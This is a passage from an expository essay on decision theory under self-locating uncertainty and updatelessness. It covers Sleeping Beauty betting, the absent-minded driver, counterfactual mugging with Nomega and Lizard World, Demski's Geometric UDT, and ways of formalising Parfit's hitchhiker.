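and the break-even price is 1/2. At 60 cents, buying gains an average of 10 cents if every purchase counts and loses 10 cents if only one does. Both calculations use the coin's ordinary odds, and neither uses the probability she gives to heads when she wakes up (her credence, as philosophers call it).

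A follower of EDT or CDT does use that credence, and must also decide how to treat the other awakening. CDT holds fixed what she does then, while EDT takes her purchase now as evidence that she also buys at the other awakening. If every purchase counts, her break-even prices are:

| Credence in heads on waking | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Only two of these combinations match the best policy. A follower of EDT with credence 1/3 counts the extra awakening twice, once in her credence and once in her payoffs. She buys at 75 cents and loses an average of 12.5 cents per experiment. A follower of CDT with credence 1/2 doesn't count it at all, so she turns down a ticket at 60 cents. We can't infer someone's credence from the price of 2/3 unless we know her decision procedure.

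Attempts to settle the credence by finding bets that guarantee a loss run into the same difficulty. Halpern describes one such argument by Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on tails. At each awakening, she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 on heads. Each bet looks fair to someone who always gives heads 1/2, but together they lose her $5 however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she loses $15 on the Sunday bet and gains $10 at her single awakening. If it lands tails, she gains $15 on the Sunday bet and loses $10 at each of her two awakenings.

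Halpern constructs the reverse case for someone who gives heads 1/3 on waking. On Sunday she pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on heads. At each awakening she pays $20 for a bet that returns $30 on tails, knowing that the bookmaker will settle it only once per experiment. She too loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Because Hitchcock settles the waking bet at every awakening and Halpern settles it once per experiment, each set of bets guarantees a loss for someone whose credence fits the other way of counting.

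If the experimenters offer the ticket at only one awakening, both rules give the same answer. Heads and tails then each lead to exactly one offer, so when she receives it she should assign tails a probability of 1/2, and the break-even price is 1/2.

### Choosing the act and leaving the credence open

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) aims to find the right act without assigning probabilities to awakenings. His theory uses the ordinary probability of each toss outcome, what the agent values, and the link between the choices she makes on different occasions. An agent accepts a link if believing in it makes it true. Identical agents can therefore accept "We shall both decide the same way" but not "We shall decide in opposite ways", because if both believed the second, they would reason alike from it and decide the same way. Armstrong describes his theory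 as a version of UDT for problems of this kind.

On Sunday, Beauty can decide what her later selves should do, and Armstrong assumes she can commit them to it. If she wants as much money as possible for a single cause, purchases on both days add up, and she should pay up to 2/3. If she cares about how well her selves do on average, two gains on tails are worth no more to her than one, so she should pay only up to 1/2. Her values therefore replace the storyteller's rule about which purchases count.

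The reader may need to know how many other people she cares about. If she averages over herself and n others who have no tickets, her break-even price is

2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n)

This is 1/2 when n is zero, about 0.65 when n is ten, and close to 2/3 for a large population. Armstrong compares this with a known difficulty for people who answer 1/2. Their probabilities depend on which observers they include in a reference class, and that class is hard to define.

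Selfishness is also ambiguous. In a variant without a Sunday, a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The possible people are Beauty and Snow White, and each is equally likely to be the one created on heads. Beauty might care only about the particular person she is. Setting aside her knowledge that she exists, there is a probability of 1/4 that she exists alone and loses the price, 1/4 that only Snow White exists, which doesn't matter to her, and 1/2 that both exist, so she should pay up to 2/3. If she instead cares about whoever has her psychology on heads, she loses the price whenever the coin lands heads and should pay only up to 1/2.

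Armstrong says he is sidestepping the question about credence. This is also the main objection to his approach, since the experimenters asked Beauty how confident she is, not what she would pay for a ticket. A commenter on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *the absent minded driver* similarly complained that UDT gives the right action without using any probability of being in one place or another, so "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying".

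Armstrong's reply is that the usual ways of giving a credence its meaning don't pick out one answer here. Even rewarding Beauty for accuracy doesn't help. Suppose that she states a probability h for heads and pays a penalty equal to the square of her error. If she pays at every awakening, she minimises her expected total by choosing h to minimise

½(1 − h)² + ½ · 2h²

which gives h = 1/3. If she pays only once per experiment, the 2 disappears and she should say 1/2.

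This is good evidence that bets and penalties can't measure her credence unless someone first specifies how to count. It doesn't prove that all credences are equally reasonable. She might still wonder how the coin landed when she wakes up, and she can't learn that from the price of a ticket.

On the other hand, knowing the right credence might not tell her what to do. *SUDT*, another LessWrong post, describes a case where a million people sit in separate rooms and a predictor tosses a coin that lands heads one time in a thousand. On heads, the predictor asks all of them to choose between "H" and "T". On tails, it asks one random person. Humanity survives only if everyone asked picks the letter that matches the coin. Being asked is a million times more likely on heads, so anyone asked should be about 99.9% sure of heads. Yet if they all therefore choose "H", humanity survives one time in a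 thousand, whereas choosing "T" would save it 999 times in a thousand. *SUDT* accepts 99.9% as an answer to someone who is curious about the coin, but denies that she should use it in an expected-utility calculation.

### The absent-minded driver

Unlike Sleeping Beauty, who can't affect how many times she wakes up, Piccione and Rubinstein's driver can affect how many times she has to decide. She is sitting in a bar, planning her journey home. The first exit from the motorway leads to a dangerous area, which is worth 0 to her. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If she passes both, she will spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The junctions look the same, and when she reaches one, she won't remember whether she has already passed the other.

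If she plans to exit, she always takes the first exit and gets 0. If she plans to drive on, she always ends up at the motel and gets 1. But she can also decide at random. Let p be her chance of driving on at each junction. Her expected payoff is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A single agent with perfect memory never does better by randomising, as *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out. The driver does, because any fixed rule makes her do the same thing twice and getting home requires two different acts.

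Suppose she has adopted this plan and reaches a junction. In 900 such journeys, she would reach the first junction 900 times and the second 600 times. By the awakening rule, the probability that she is at the first is 3/5. When she left the bar, she was certain that she would come to the first junction, so she learns nothing new by arriving at a junction.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show that such a change can make sense even for someone who controls nothing. A passenger as forgetful as the driver rides in a car that leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two junctions. He gives the car a 1/4 chance of passing both when he is at the start, and a 1/3 chance when he is at a junction. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both is therefore a bad purchase at the start but a good one at a junction. If he buys at every junction he reaches, he makes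 an average profit of $5 per journey, because he holds two tickets whenever they pay. Like Beauty's ticket, this one is worth more if each purchase counts separately.

The trouble starts when the driver uses her new belief to reconsider the plan. If she is at the first junction, a chance p of driving on is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If she is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. Holding her belief at 3/5, she gets

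(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for her original plan. She seems to have a good reason to change her mind, although her preferences are the same and she has learned nothing unexpected. But if she drove on with probability 1/3 at both junctions, her journey would be worth only 1 on average, instead of 4/3.

### What the driver can vary

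The calculation that gives 1/3 changes her chance of driving on at both junctions but keeps a belief based on the old chance. If she drove on only a third of the time, she would reach the second junction less often, and her probability of being at the first would be 3/4. Piccione and Rubinstein suggest this diagnosis when they observe that, in Savage's theory, a state must not depend on the act. "Being at the second junction" does depend on it. The student's table of "will pass" and "won't pass" had the same defect for CDT.

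The figure of 1/3 would be correct for a different story. Suppose someone records thousands of journeys under the original plan, picks one junction visit at random, and lets the driver reset her chance from then on. Three fifths of the visits are to the first junction whatever new chance she chooses, because she made her earlier choices under the old plan. In Piccione and Rubinstein's story, a driver who changes her mind at junctions would already have done so at the first one.

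Repairing the belief without changing anything else doesn't bring back the original plan. We can look for a chance of driving on that remains best given the belief it produces, 1 / (1 + p). The only one is 4/9, which is worth about 1.19. A commenter under Dai's post instead let the belief change as p changes, which makes the payoff

2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p)

The best p is then about 0.53. This expression counts every journey past the first junction twice and divides by the number of junctions visited. It measures payoff per visit, which the driver can raise by making fewer visits, but she gets paid once per journey.

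In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no inconsistency. At a junction, the driver can decide only what to do there. She has to take what she does at the other junction as given, although she knows that whatever reasoning is right at one is right at both. Suppose that she expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other junction. Exiting now is worth

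(3/5) · 0 + (2/5) · 4 = 1.6

If she is at the first junction and drives on, her prospects at the second are (1/3) · 4 + (2/3) · 1, or 2. Driving on now is therefore worth

(3/5) · 2 + (2/5) · 1 = 1.6

The acts score the same, so she has no reason to depart from her plan.

| What she varies | What she holds fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her chance of driving on at both junctions, from the bar | nothing about where she is | drive on with probability 2/3 |
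| Her chance at both junctions, from one of them | a 3/5 belief that it is the first | drive on with probability 1/3 |
| Her act at this junction | the 3/5 belief, and a chance of 2/3 at the other | both acts are worth 1.6 |

This reply needs the awakening rule. The run rule divides each journey's probability equally among the junctions it visits, so the driver assigns probability 2/3, instead of 3/5, to being at the first junction. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and driving on is worth 5/3, so she should always drive on. The run rule can still support the original plan if she varies her chance of driving on at both junctions together and recalculates each journey's probability to match. Piccione and Rubinstein report in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that Adam Grove and Halpern showed that her expected payoff at a junction then equals her expected payoff at the start. The beliefs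 that work for the driver depend on how she treats her choice at the other junction, as they did for Beauty and her ticket.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's method also gives no stable answer if the driver can't randomise. If she plans to drive on, she is equally likely to be at either junction. Exiting is then worth 2 and driving on is worth 1, so she should exit. But if she plans to exit, she must be at the first junction, and driving on would get her home. Piccione and Rubinstein think this version shows the paradox in its strongest form.

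Piccione and Rubinstein also ask why someone who changes her mind at one junction should expect to act differently at another that looks identical. Aumann, Hart and Perry had dismissed controlling the other junction as a kind of wizardry. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious for a rational person to act as if she consisted of independent agents. This is the same disagreement as the one between CDT and EDT, but without a predictor. The LessWrong wiki's *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that the driver's choices match only because of her poor memory.

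### What a game tree leaves out

Economists usually draw the driver's problem as a game tree, a diagram that branches at each choice or chance event. A line around both junctions shows that she can't tell them apart. The tree includes every possible journey and every payoff, but it is compatible with each of the calculations above.

According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Halpern observed in *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees* that the line around the junctions doesn't show what the driver knows about her own strategy, and he proposed a richer model in which one can state this explicitly. The 3/5 belief assumes that she remembers planning to drive on two times in three. If she has forgotten the plan as well as the junctions, she doesn't have the 2/3 probability needed to calculate that belief.

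A tree also doesn't specify when she may reconsider. Halpern studied the assumption that she does so only the first time she reaches a junction. Whenever she reconsiders, she then gives probability 1 to being at the first junction, and the calculation again recommends 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption hard to interpret. They ask why a driver who reviews her plan and decides to keep it should rule out being at the second junction.

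*A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (Gilboa, 1997) proposes redrawing the tree, arguing that no one should model a decision problem so that an agent can pass through two decision points it can't tell apart. Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who have the same interests and are equally likely to act first. If both use the same strategy, each should drive on with probability 2/3. But the new game also allows one agent always to exit and the other always to drive on. The car then gets home half the time, when the agent who drives on acts first, so the average payoff is 2. The driver in the original story can't achieve this, as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, so the new game isn't quite a translation of that story.

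*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) recommends separating the story from any attempt to formalize it, and finds no contradiction in the story itself. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the best plan or work it out again at each junction. UDT does this by choosing one policy for both junctions, so a driver who has forgotten her plan can work out the 2/3 again from the three payoffs without deciding how likely she is to be at the first junction.

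## Possibilities the story never mentions: Nomega and Lizard World

The absent-minded driver's prior covers only the journeys that the motorway allows, and the usual prior for counterfactual mugging contains only heads and tails. But an agent that has to learn what sort of world it lives in needs a wide prior, which also gives weight to possibilities the story never mentions. If what happens in some of those possibilities depends on the agent's policy, they can change what UDT recommends.

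### A being who pays people to refuse

With even odds on the coin, a policy of paying the mugger $100 on tails is worth $4,950. A commenter under Nesov's original post added a second predictor, Nomega, which works out how the woman would answer the mugger. Without asking her anything or offering her a choice, Nomega gives her $10,000 if she would refuse and nothing if she would pay.

The commenter then imagined a magic box with a number p written on it. When the woman opens the box, Nomega comes out with probability p. Otherwise the mugger comes out and plays its usual game. Before she opens it, her policies are worth

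EU(pay) = 4,950(1 − p)

EU(refuse) = 10,000p

Paying is better if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 0.331. At p = 1/2, paying is worth $2,475 and refusing $5,000, so under UDT she refuses even when the mugger comes out and she can see that it isn't Nomega. Followers of EDT and CDT refuse whatever p is, because they condition on tails.

Suppose the woman in Nesov's story has a prior that gives probability m to the mugger and n to Nomega, and nothing else in it depends on her policy. Then she should pay only if 4,950m is more than 10,000n, that is, if n is less than 0.495m. With a one-in-a-million chance of the mugger, a one-in-two-million chance of Nomega is enough that she should refuse. Readers who say that UDT pays are assuming that Nomega is less than about half as likely as the mugger.

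In the LessWrong discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?*, one contributor accepted this and said that a real agent would presumably have a broad prior and would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. The person who started the discussion wasn't satisfied, because the mugger can convince the woman that it is real and honest only after she meets it. If she may use that evidence, why may she not also use the evidence that the coin landed tails? If she may not use it, all that matters is how likely each being was under her original prior.

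Nesov's idea of coordinating with other versions of oneself is a middle position between the two. The versions who hear "heads" and "tails" both know about the mugger's offer, so they can use that knowledge to coordinate. But a version who meets Nomega has met a different being, and the woman would have to set aside her knowledge of whom she has met to coordinate with that version as well. So we need to specify in the story which versions count.

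Another LessWrong contributor reported that Nesov had admitted he didn't know what he would do if the mugger turned up in real life, because he didn't know whether such beings outnumber Nomegas. In their exchange, Nesov said the mugger would have to convince the woman that Nomega *couldn't* exist, in the sense that worlds containing one never had much weight in her prior. Proving that no Nomega exists wouldn't be enough, he said. The contributor said that convincing her would be very hard.

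### Arguments for leaving Nomega out

Nesov's main reply to the objection was that if we allow beings the story never mentions, no thought experiment has a definite answer under UDT. Someone could equally well invent a being who pays $50,000 to people who would pay the mugger, or one who rewards people for betraying their partner in a prisoner's dilemma. EDT and CDT have a similar problem, since a refrigerator might fall from the sky onto the boxes in Newcomb's problem, and nobody thinks a model of the problem should include that.

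A contributor to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* justified this practice by saying that thought experiments test particular features of a decision theory, so we should change the experiment if the prior weight of anti-muggers starts to affect the result. This is reasonable for a theorist who wants to know how UDT handles a coin, but it doesn't help the woman, because she can't stipulate that her own prior contains no Nomega.

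Another reply is that opposite possibilities cancel. For every being who rewards refusers there could be one who rewards payers, and neither seems more likely. The mugger also has an opposite, which makes the same speech but pays people who would refuse. That opposite is lying about its rule, so someone who trusts the mugger can give the possibility of meeting it very little probability.

The cancelling doesn't have to be exact. If n′ is the probability of a being who pays $10,000 to people who would pay the mugger, the woman should pay as long as n − n′ is less than 0.495m. With larger prizes, n and n′ have to be much closer. For a prize of $10 billion, a difference of one two-millionth of m is enough to reverse the advice. The commenter who proposed the argument said he was uneasy because he couldn't prove that small differences don't determine the answer when the stakes are high.

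The third reply uses a simplicity prior, which gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its shortest description is, typically halving the weight for each extra bit. Nomega should have the longer description, because it includes the mugger's game plus a being who cares how people would play it. Two extra bits are enough, but one isn't quite, because it only makes n equal to 0.5m. A commenter suggested that the difference might be 100 bits or more. At 100 bits, Nomega's prize would have to exceed $6 × 10³³ before the woman should refuse.

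This reply works only if there is a limit to how much a prize can be worth to her, because it takes hardly any longer to describe a prize of 10⁴⁰ dollars than one of $10,000. It also assumes that the description has to mention the mugger. A being who rewarded some general trait that happened to include refusing muggers might be quite simple to describe.

### Lizard World

Demski's example in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is similar. Suppose the woman's prior gives some weight to ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value conditioning on observations for its own sake. They will reward her greatly if her policy always matches what a decision theory that conditions on observations would recommend if it ignored their reward. Such a theory tells her to refuse the mugger on Earth, so the lizards reward her for having a policy of refusing.

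Let e be the prior weight of Lizard World and R the reward, and suppose that she is certain to meet the mugger if she is on Earth. UDT refuses the mugger if

eR > (1 − e) × 4,950

Demski's example sets e to one half, so a reward of more than $4,950 is enough. If e is one in a million, R has to exceed about $4.95 billion. This higher threshold depends on the mugger being certain to appear on Earth. If the mugger also has only a one-in-a-million chance of appearing there, a reward of $4,950 is enough again.

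Some readers objected that there could be as many anti-lizards, who reward the opposite behaviour, as lizards. Demski agreed that he had overstated the case by implying that a broad prior would make UDT obey imaginary lizards. He still doubted that everything would cancel out, and expected that in many situations such possibilities would influence an agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own surroundings would.

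### Why looking around doesn't help

The woman can look out of the window and see no lizards. Suppose this view is a billion times more likely on Earth than in Lizard World. If e was one in a million, conditioning on the view reduces it to about one in 10¹⁵, and each further observation reduces it again. Someone who conditions and finds herself on Earth also has no way to earn the lizards' reward.

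UDT can also use evidence, but only by choosing a policy that responds to it. In the umbrella problem, this led to the same choices as conditioning, because what the walker did on hearing "dry" had no effect in worlds where the forecast was "rain".

This doesn't work with the lizards. They reward her for what she would do on seeing Earth, so her act on Earth matters in Lizard World no matter how clearly she can see which world she is in. The term eR keeps its full weight for as long as she lives.

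A poor prior usually does little harm to an agent that learns by conditioning. Sterkenburg and de Heide cite well-known results on the merging of opinions, by which the choice of prior "does not matter too much" for such an agent. Those results hold only under certain conditions, such as that the prior doesn't rule out the truth, but UDT has no comparable protection against a possibility that rewards it for what it does elsewhere.

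In a comment on Demski's essay, Wei Dai asked whether any of this is specific to UDT. An agent that conditions on its observations might also start out nearly certain that a God who never intervenes in the world will reward it after death for not eating apples, and it would then avoid apples all its life. Wei Dai asked why we shouldn't just say that a reasonable prior gives such Gods, and such lizards, very little weight.

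Demski replied that an agent who conditions has several defences. Evidence can count against the God, a simplicity prior can penalise such hypotheses unless there is good reason to believe them, and someone can correct the agent's estimates by telling it that they are wrong. But evidence and correction don't change the prior weight on Lizard World, and he didn't expect simplicity to rule it out either.

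Dai's example shows that learning can't rescue every bad prior, because a God who never intervenes leaves no evidence to condition on. Lizard World raises an additional problem, because the woman has excellent evidence that she isn't there, yet under UDT she still has to act as though the lizards might be watching. Dai thought the remedy would come more from philosophy than from learning, since part of philosophy's job is to work out what our priors should be.

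### What it takes to face a problem

Lizard World is relevant to Demski's three conditions for saying that an agent "faces" counterfactual mugging. The agent must have learned a fair amount about the world, it must have good evidence that it is in this problem, and nothing else in its prior may give UDT a reason to act differently.

The agent can meet the first two conditions by gathering evidence, but not the third, which concerns weights that UDT never revises. The same difficulty arose with the mugger. An agent following EDT or CDT needs only the first two, because possibilities it has ruled out by observation no longer affect its choice.

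To make UDT learn, Demski considers two requirements. P₀ is the agent's original prior, and Pₙ is that prior conditioned on the first n observations.

- Learning-UDT: for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility under Pₙ.
- Eventual Learning: at time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P₍f(t)₎, where f(t) keeps growing without limit.

Under Eventual Learning, the agent's prior lags behind its observations but eventually takes in each of them. An agent with f(t) = t has no lag and simply conditions on its observations. Demski has a slower f in mind, so that the agent would still learn to pay a mugger who tossed a new coin each time.

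Suppose the woman always uses the beliefs she had a year ago. When the mugger tosses a new coin, those beliefs give it even odds, so she pays. Once she has been on Earth for a year, those beliefs also reflect the evidence that she isn't in Lizard World, so that possibility no longer influences her decision.

### The same coin every week

Demski tests the idea on a repeated version of the mugging. A week after the woman pays, the predictor asks her for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that she would pay on tails.

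Under UDT with even odds, she pays every time, because each payment has an expected value of $4,950 under the original prior. By the hundredth week she has paid $10,000 over a coin toss she has known about for nearly two years. Demski expects many readers to have doubts by then. For those who don't, he replaces the coin with a digit of pi.

With a lag of one year, she pays 52 times and stops. Learning-UDT's requirement is impossible to meet here. The original prior requires her to keep paying and any later prior that includes the toss requires her to refuse, so no behaviour eventually satisfies both. An agent could meet the requirement only if its prior excluded games like this one. An imaginary critic in Demski's essay says that this amounts to advising people to be delusional, since nothing in reality forbids such games.

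Dai saw nothing wrong with paying every week, and another commenter said the case was no different from a single mugger who asks for a recurring payment. Demski accepted that the example mainly persuades people who already agree with him, and he thought Lizard World was the better argument.

Before she hears about the toss, the woman would like to commit herself to paying forever, because each week after the first year is worth another $4,950 in expectation. She would therefore remove the lag if she could rewrite her own decision procedure, as Demski's critic points out. Demski answers that nobody had proved that UDT agents wouldn't rewrite theirs either. A commenter suspected that they would, since an agent's later decisions may be correlated with different facts from its current ones.

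Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched some basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, in *Understanding Trust* (2025), which also examines several versions of UDT. Demski told the commenter that for such results he expected to have to assume that the environment responds to an agent's policy and not to how the agent arrived at it.

### Letting the possibilities bargain

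Using a lag does not account for how much is at stake. Demski also describes an approach that treats the different possibilities as parties bargaining over the policy, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a contributor called Diffractor. He borrows a rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which chooses the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

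In his example, the woman has $500 and the mugger will ask for $100 five times on one coin toss. The parties are heads and tails, and each gets $0 if they fail to agree.

| Times she pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
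| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best, though only slightly better than paying three times. An agent who maximised average wealth at even odds would pay all five times. If the woman had more money and the mugger asked more often, this rule would have her give up just under half her savings.

The result depends heavily on the $0. Without an agreement, she would presumably refuse the mugger and keep her $500 whichever way the coin landed. Tails then has nothing to gain from any payment, so the bargain is never to pay. Demski himself says that the losing side has no motive to bargain over a single mugging, and that the payments would have to be imagined as part of some larger deal.

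His *Geometric UDT* (November 2025) turns the idea into a definite proposal. It starts with a machine that will make either rainbows or puppies for people and has to find out which they value. The two possibilities are equally likely. Rainbows are worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and puppies are worth 90 to people who value puppies. If people care only about their own world, the best policy is to find out what they value and make it, which is worth 95 on average.

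But suppose people care just as much about what the machine would have made in the other world. Making rainbows everywhere is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they don't, which averages to 100. Finding out what they value is still worth 95. So under UDT the machine makes rainbows even after discovering that people want puppies. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbors".

In *Geometric UDT*, each hypothesis gets at least what it would get from an agent that conditions, and the agent maximises the product of the gains above that minimum. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain without the other losing, so the machine can make what people want. Ordinary UDT would accept that policy only if the prior probability of rainbows were lowered from 1/2 to 9/19. Demski describes this as using a "fair prior" in place of the "honest prior".

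One commenter thought the machine should make rainbows everywhere. He argued that if people don't care which world the rainbows or puppies are in, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right for people whose preferences were half for rainbows and half for puppies, but he had in mind people who value only one of the two and don't yet know which.

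The proposal does less well with the lizards. An agent that conditions already earns their reward, so any agreement to pay muggers would leave it worse off in Lizard World, which therefore seems to have a veto, however small its prior weight. But Earth has the same veto. Lizards who wanted the woman to throw away her savings couldn't make her, because she would do better on Earth by conditioning.

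Someone also has to decide how to divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, tails vetoes paying the mugger. If "the mugger tosses a fair coin" is a single hypothesis, that hypothesis gains $4,950 from paying, and the woman pays. Demski suggests giving more weight to the gains of more probable hypotheses, partly to make the division matter less, but this doesn't remove a veto. He also points out that two hypotheses with exactly opposite values block every improvement, because whatever helps one hurts the other.

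Martín Soto doubts that any formal rule can solve the problem in general. In his February 2024 essay, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he grants that UDT is the right way to maximise expected value under a given prior, but expects agents who follow it to do worse on average in complex environments because they get stuck with bad priors. In a comment on Demski's essay, he argued that an agent that conditions can fall into traps where learning something harms it, while one that doesn't is stuck with its prior forever, and that an agent can't know in advance which facts are safe to learn.

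Demski answered that an agent who pays the repeated mugger some of the time can get some of each of two conflicting benefits. Soto replied that this is possible across several cases but not in any single one. He seems to be right, since each fact is either in the prior at a given moment or not. But Demski needs only a tolerable compromise over many decisions. Soto agreed that it is worth discussing which compromises people would accept, and would look for them by studying the actual world and people's actual priors.

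### A possibility that occurs to her later

The lizards cause trouble because the prior includes them. The name "open-minded updatelessness" comes from a 2023 essay about the opposite problem, a prior that leaves out something important. In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin consider an agent who commits to a policy and then thinks of a possibility that hadn't occurred to her.

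Their example is a game of Chicken. Alice and another driver head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The other driver chooses first and can predict perfectly how Alice will respond. She gets 0 if the other driver swerves and she doesn't, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. If she is someone who never swerves, the other driver foresees this and swerves, so she commits to driving straight.

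Now the other driver comes straight at her, which was impossible under her prior. She realizes that some drivers might be crazy and go straight whatever they predict. If c is the probability of meeting one, never swerving is worth −10c, and swerving when the other driver doesn't is worth −1. She should swerve if c is above 1/10.

A closed-minded agent ignores the new thought and crashes. An open-minded one asks what c should have been at the start, if she had thought of crazy drivers then, and follows the policy that this prior recommends. She doesn't condition on what she sees. If she did, she would conclude that the other driver was certainly crazy, because a normal one would have swerved. So if she decides that c should have been 5%, she knowingly stays on course and crashes.

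If Alice decides that c should have been one half, she swerves, and a normal driver can exploit this. The driver predicts that driving straight at her will make her think of crazy drivers and swerve, so it drives straight and she gets −1. The same driver would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. Macé, Clifton and Kollin show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They would rather Alice followed that policy.

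The LessWrong wiki's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* now uses the name for any approach that allows some changes in probability without conditioning on everything. The 2023 version permits changes only when the agent thinks of something new, so it would not let her change the probability of lizards she had considered from the start.

It would apply to someone who has only just heard of Nomega. She has to work out what probability Nomega should have had all along, and philosophers disagree about how to do this. A popular rule, proposed by the economists Karni and Vierø, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), deny that this rule always holds, because thinking of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Even where the rule holds, it fixes only the odds of heads against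 tails, which were never in doubt. She still has to choose a p above or below 0.331.

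## Ways of writing the prior into the problem

Readers can disagree about Nomega and crazy drivers because the stories don't give their probabilities. Demski addresses this kind of ambiguity by making the prior part of the problem. The writer then has to choose a format for the prior, and the format can favour one decision theory before the writer assigns any probabilities.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is short enough to write out in several formats. A traveller is stranded in the desert and will die unless a passing driver takes him to town. He has no money with him, so she asks him to promise to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She takes him only if she thinks he will pay, and she reads people's intentions correctly 99% of the time. Once they are in town, she can't make him pay. He values his life at $1,000,000.

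If his policy is to pay, she takes him 99% of the time, so the policy is worth 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. If his policy is not to pay, he survives only when she misreads him, so it is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. Under UDT, he should therefore pay. Under EDT and CDT, he should keep the money when he gets to town, because he is already safe and paying would only lose him $1,000.

### A matrix with conditional probabilities

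| | She takes him | She leaves him |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on reaching town | $999,000 (probability 0.99) | $0 (probability 0.01) |
| Don't pay on reaching town | $1,000,000 (probability 0.01) | $0 (probability 0.99) |

The story gives one accuracy, but each row of the matrix has its own probabilities. The writer therefore has to state separately how well the driver reads people who will pay and people who won't, which removes one of the ambiguities in Newcomb's problem. If the traveller chooses before he knows whether the driver will take him, the matrix gives EDT all the information it requires.

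The matrix doesn't show when he chooses. A man left in the desert never gets the chance to pay, so the top right-hand cell makes sense only if the rows are policies. If the rows are acts he performs in town, he already knows that she took him there, so the right-hand column no longer applies and refusing to pay is better by $1,000. The matrix also has no place to state why the probabilities differ between rows, which a follower of CDT needs to know.

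A stricter matrix, in the tradition of Savage, gives each column a single probability that applies to every row. If x is the probability that she takes him, paying is worth $999,000x and refusing is worth $1,000,000x, so refusing is better for any x above zero. The writer could instead label the columns "she reads him correctly" and "she misreads him", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. Paying is then worth $989,010 and refusing $10,000, as before. A causal theorist would reject these columns for a decision made in town, because the traveller can make her reading wrong by keeping the money.

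### A Bayes net

A Bayes net requires the writer to state which quantities depend on which and to give a probability table for each. A net for the hitchhiker could start with his decision procedure, with one arrow to the driver's reading of him, which determines whether she drives him to town, and another to what he does in town.

As in Newcomb's problem, CDT varies only the hitchhiker's act, so he refuses to pay, while FDT varies the output of his decision procedure, which also changes the driver's reading of him. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) does the FDT calculation for a driver who detects lies 70% of the time. It counts death as a loss of $1,000,000, so setting the procedure to "refuse" costs $700,000 on average. If the driver recognises honest promises equally often, "pay" costs $300,700 on average.

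Both calculations use the same arrows, and the net doesn't mark which quantity he controls. The writer can still favour one side by leaving something out. For example, a net with only the reading, the rescue and the payment favours CDT because it has no procedure for FDT to vary. In Newcomb's problem, for which Wolpert and Benford found two incompatible nets, the writer also has to choose the arrows.

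The net needs a prior probability that a traveller's procedure pays. Neither calculation uses this number, but an onlooker would need it to work out how likely a rescued traveller is to pay.

The 0.99 on the arrow from the procedure to the reading is hard to interpret because his procedure actually has one output, and the table must also describe what would probably happen if it had the other. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition. Someone writing a net can stipulate these probabilities without a method for computing them.

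### A game tree

In a game tree, the writer must put the moves in order. The driver decides before the traveller reaches town, so her move comes first. If the tree treats her move as a chance event, its probability can't depend on what he does later. Once in town, he compares $999,000 with $1,000,000 and refuses to pay. If she is instead a player with her own payoffs, she can work out that he will refuse, and she can leave him in the desert. Economists usually solve trees this way, reasoning backwards from the last move, which gives the same choice in town as CDT.

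The writer has to change the tree to make use of the 99%. One way is to have the traveller begin by forming an intention that he can't change later. Another is to have the driver imagine him in town so vividly that the imagined traveller can't tell he isn't really there. The writer then draws a line joining the imagined decision to the real one to show that the traveller can't distinguish them.

| How the tree begins | What he chooses | Paying is worth | Refusing is worth |
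|---|---|---|---|
| She takes him with a fixed probability x | an act in town | $999,000x | $1,000,000x |
| He forms an intention he can't change | the intention | $989,010 | $10,000 |
| She imagines his decision in town | a rule for both decisions | $989,010 | $10,000 |

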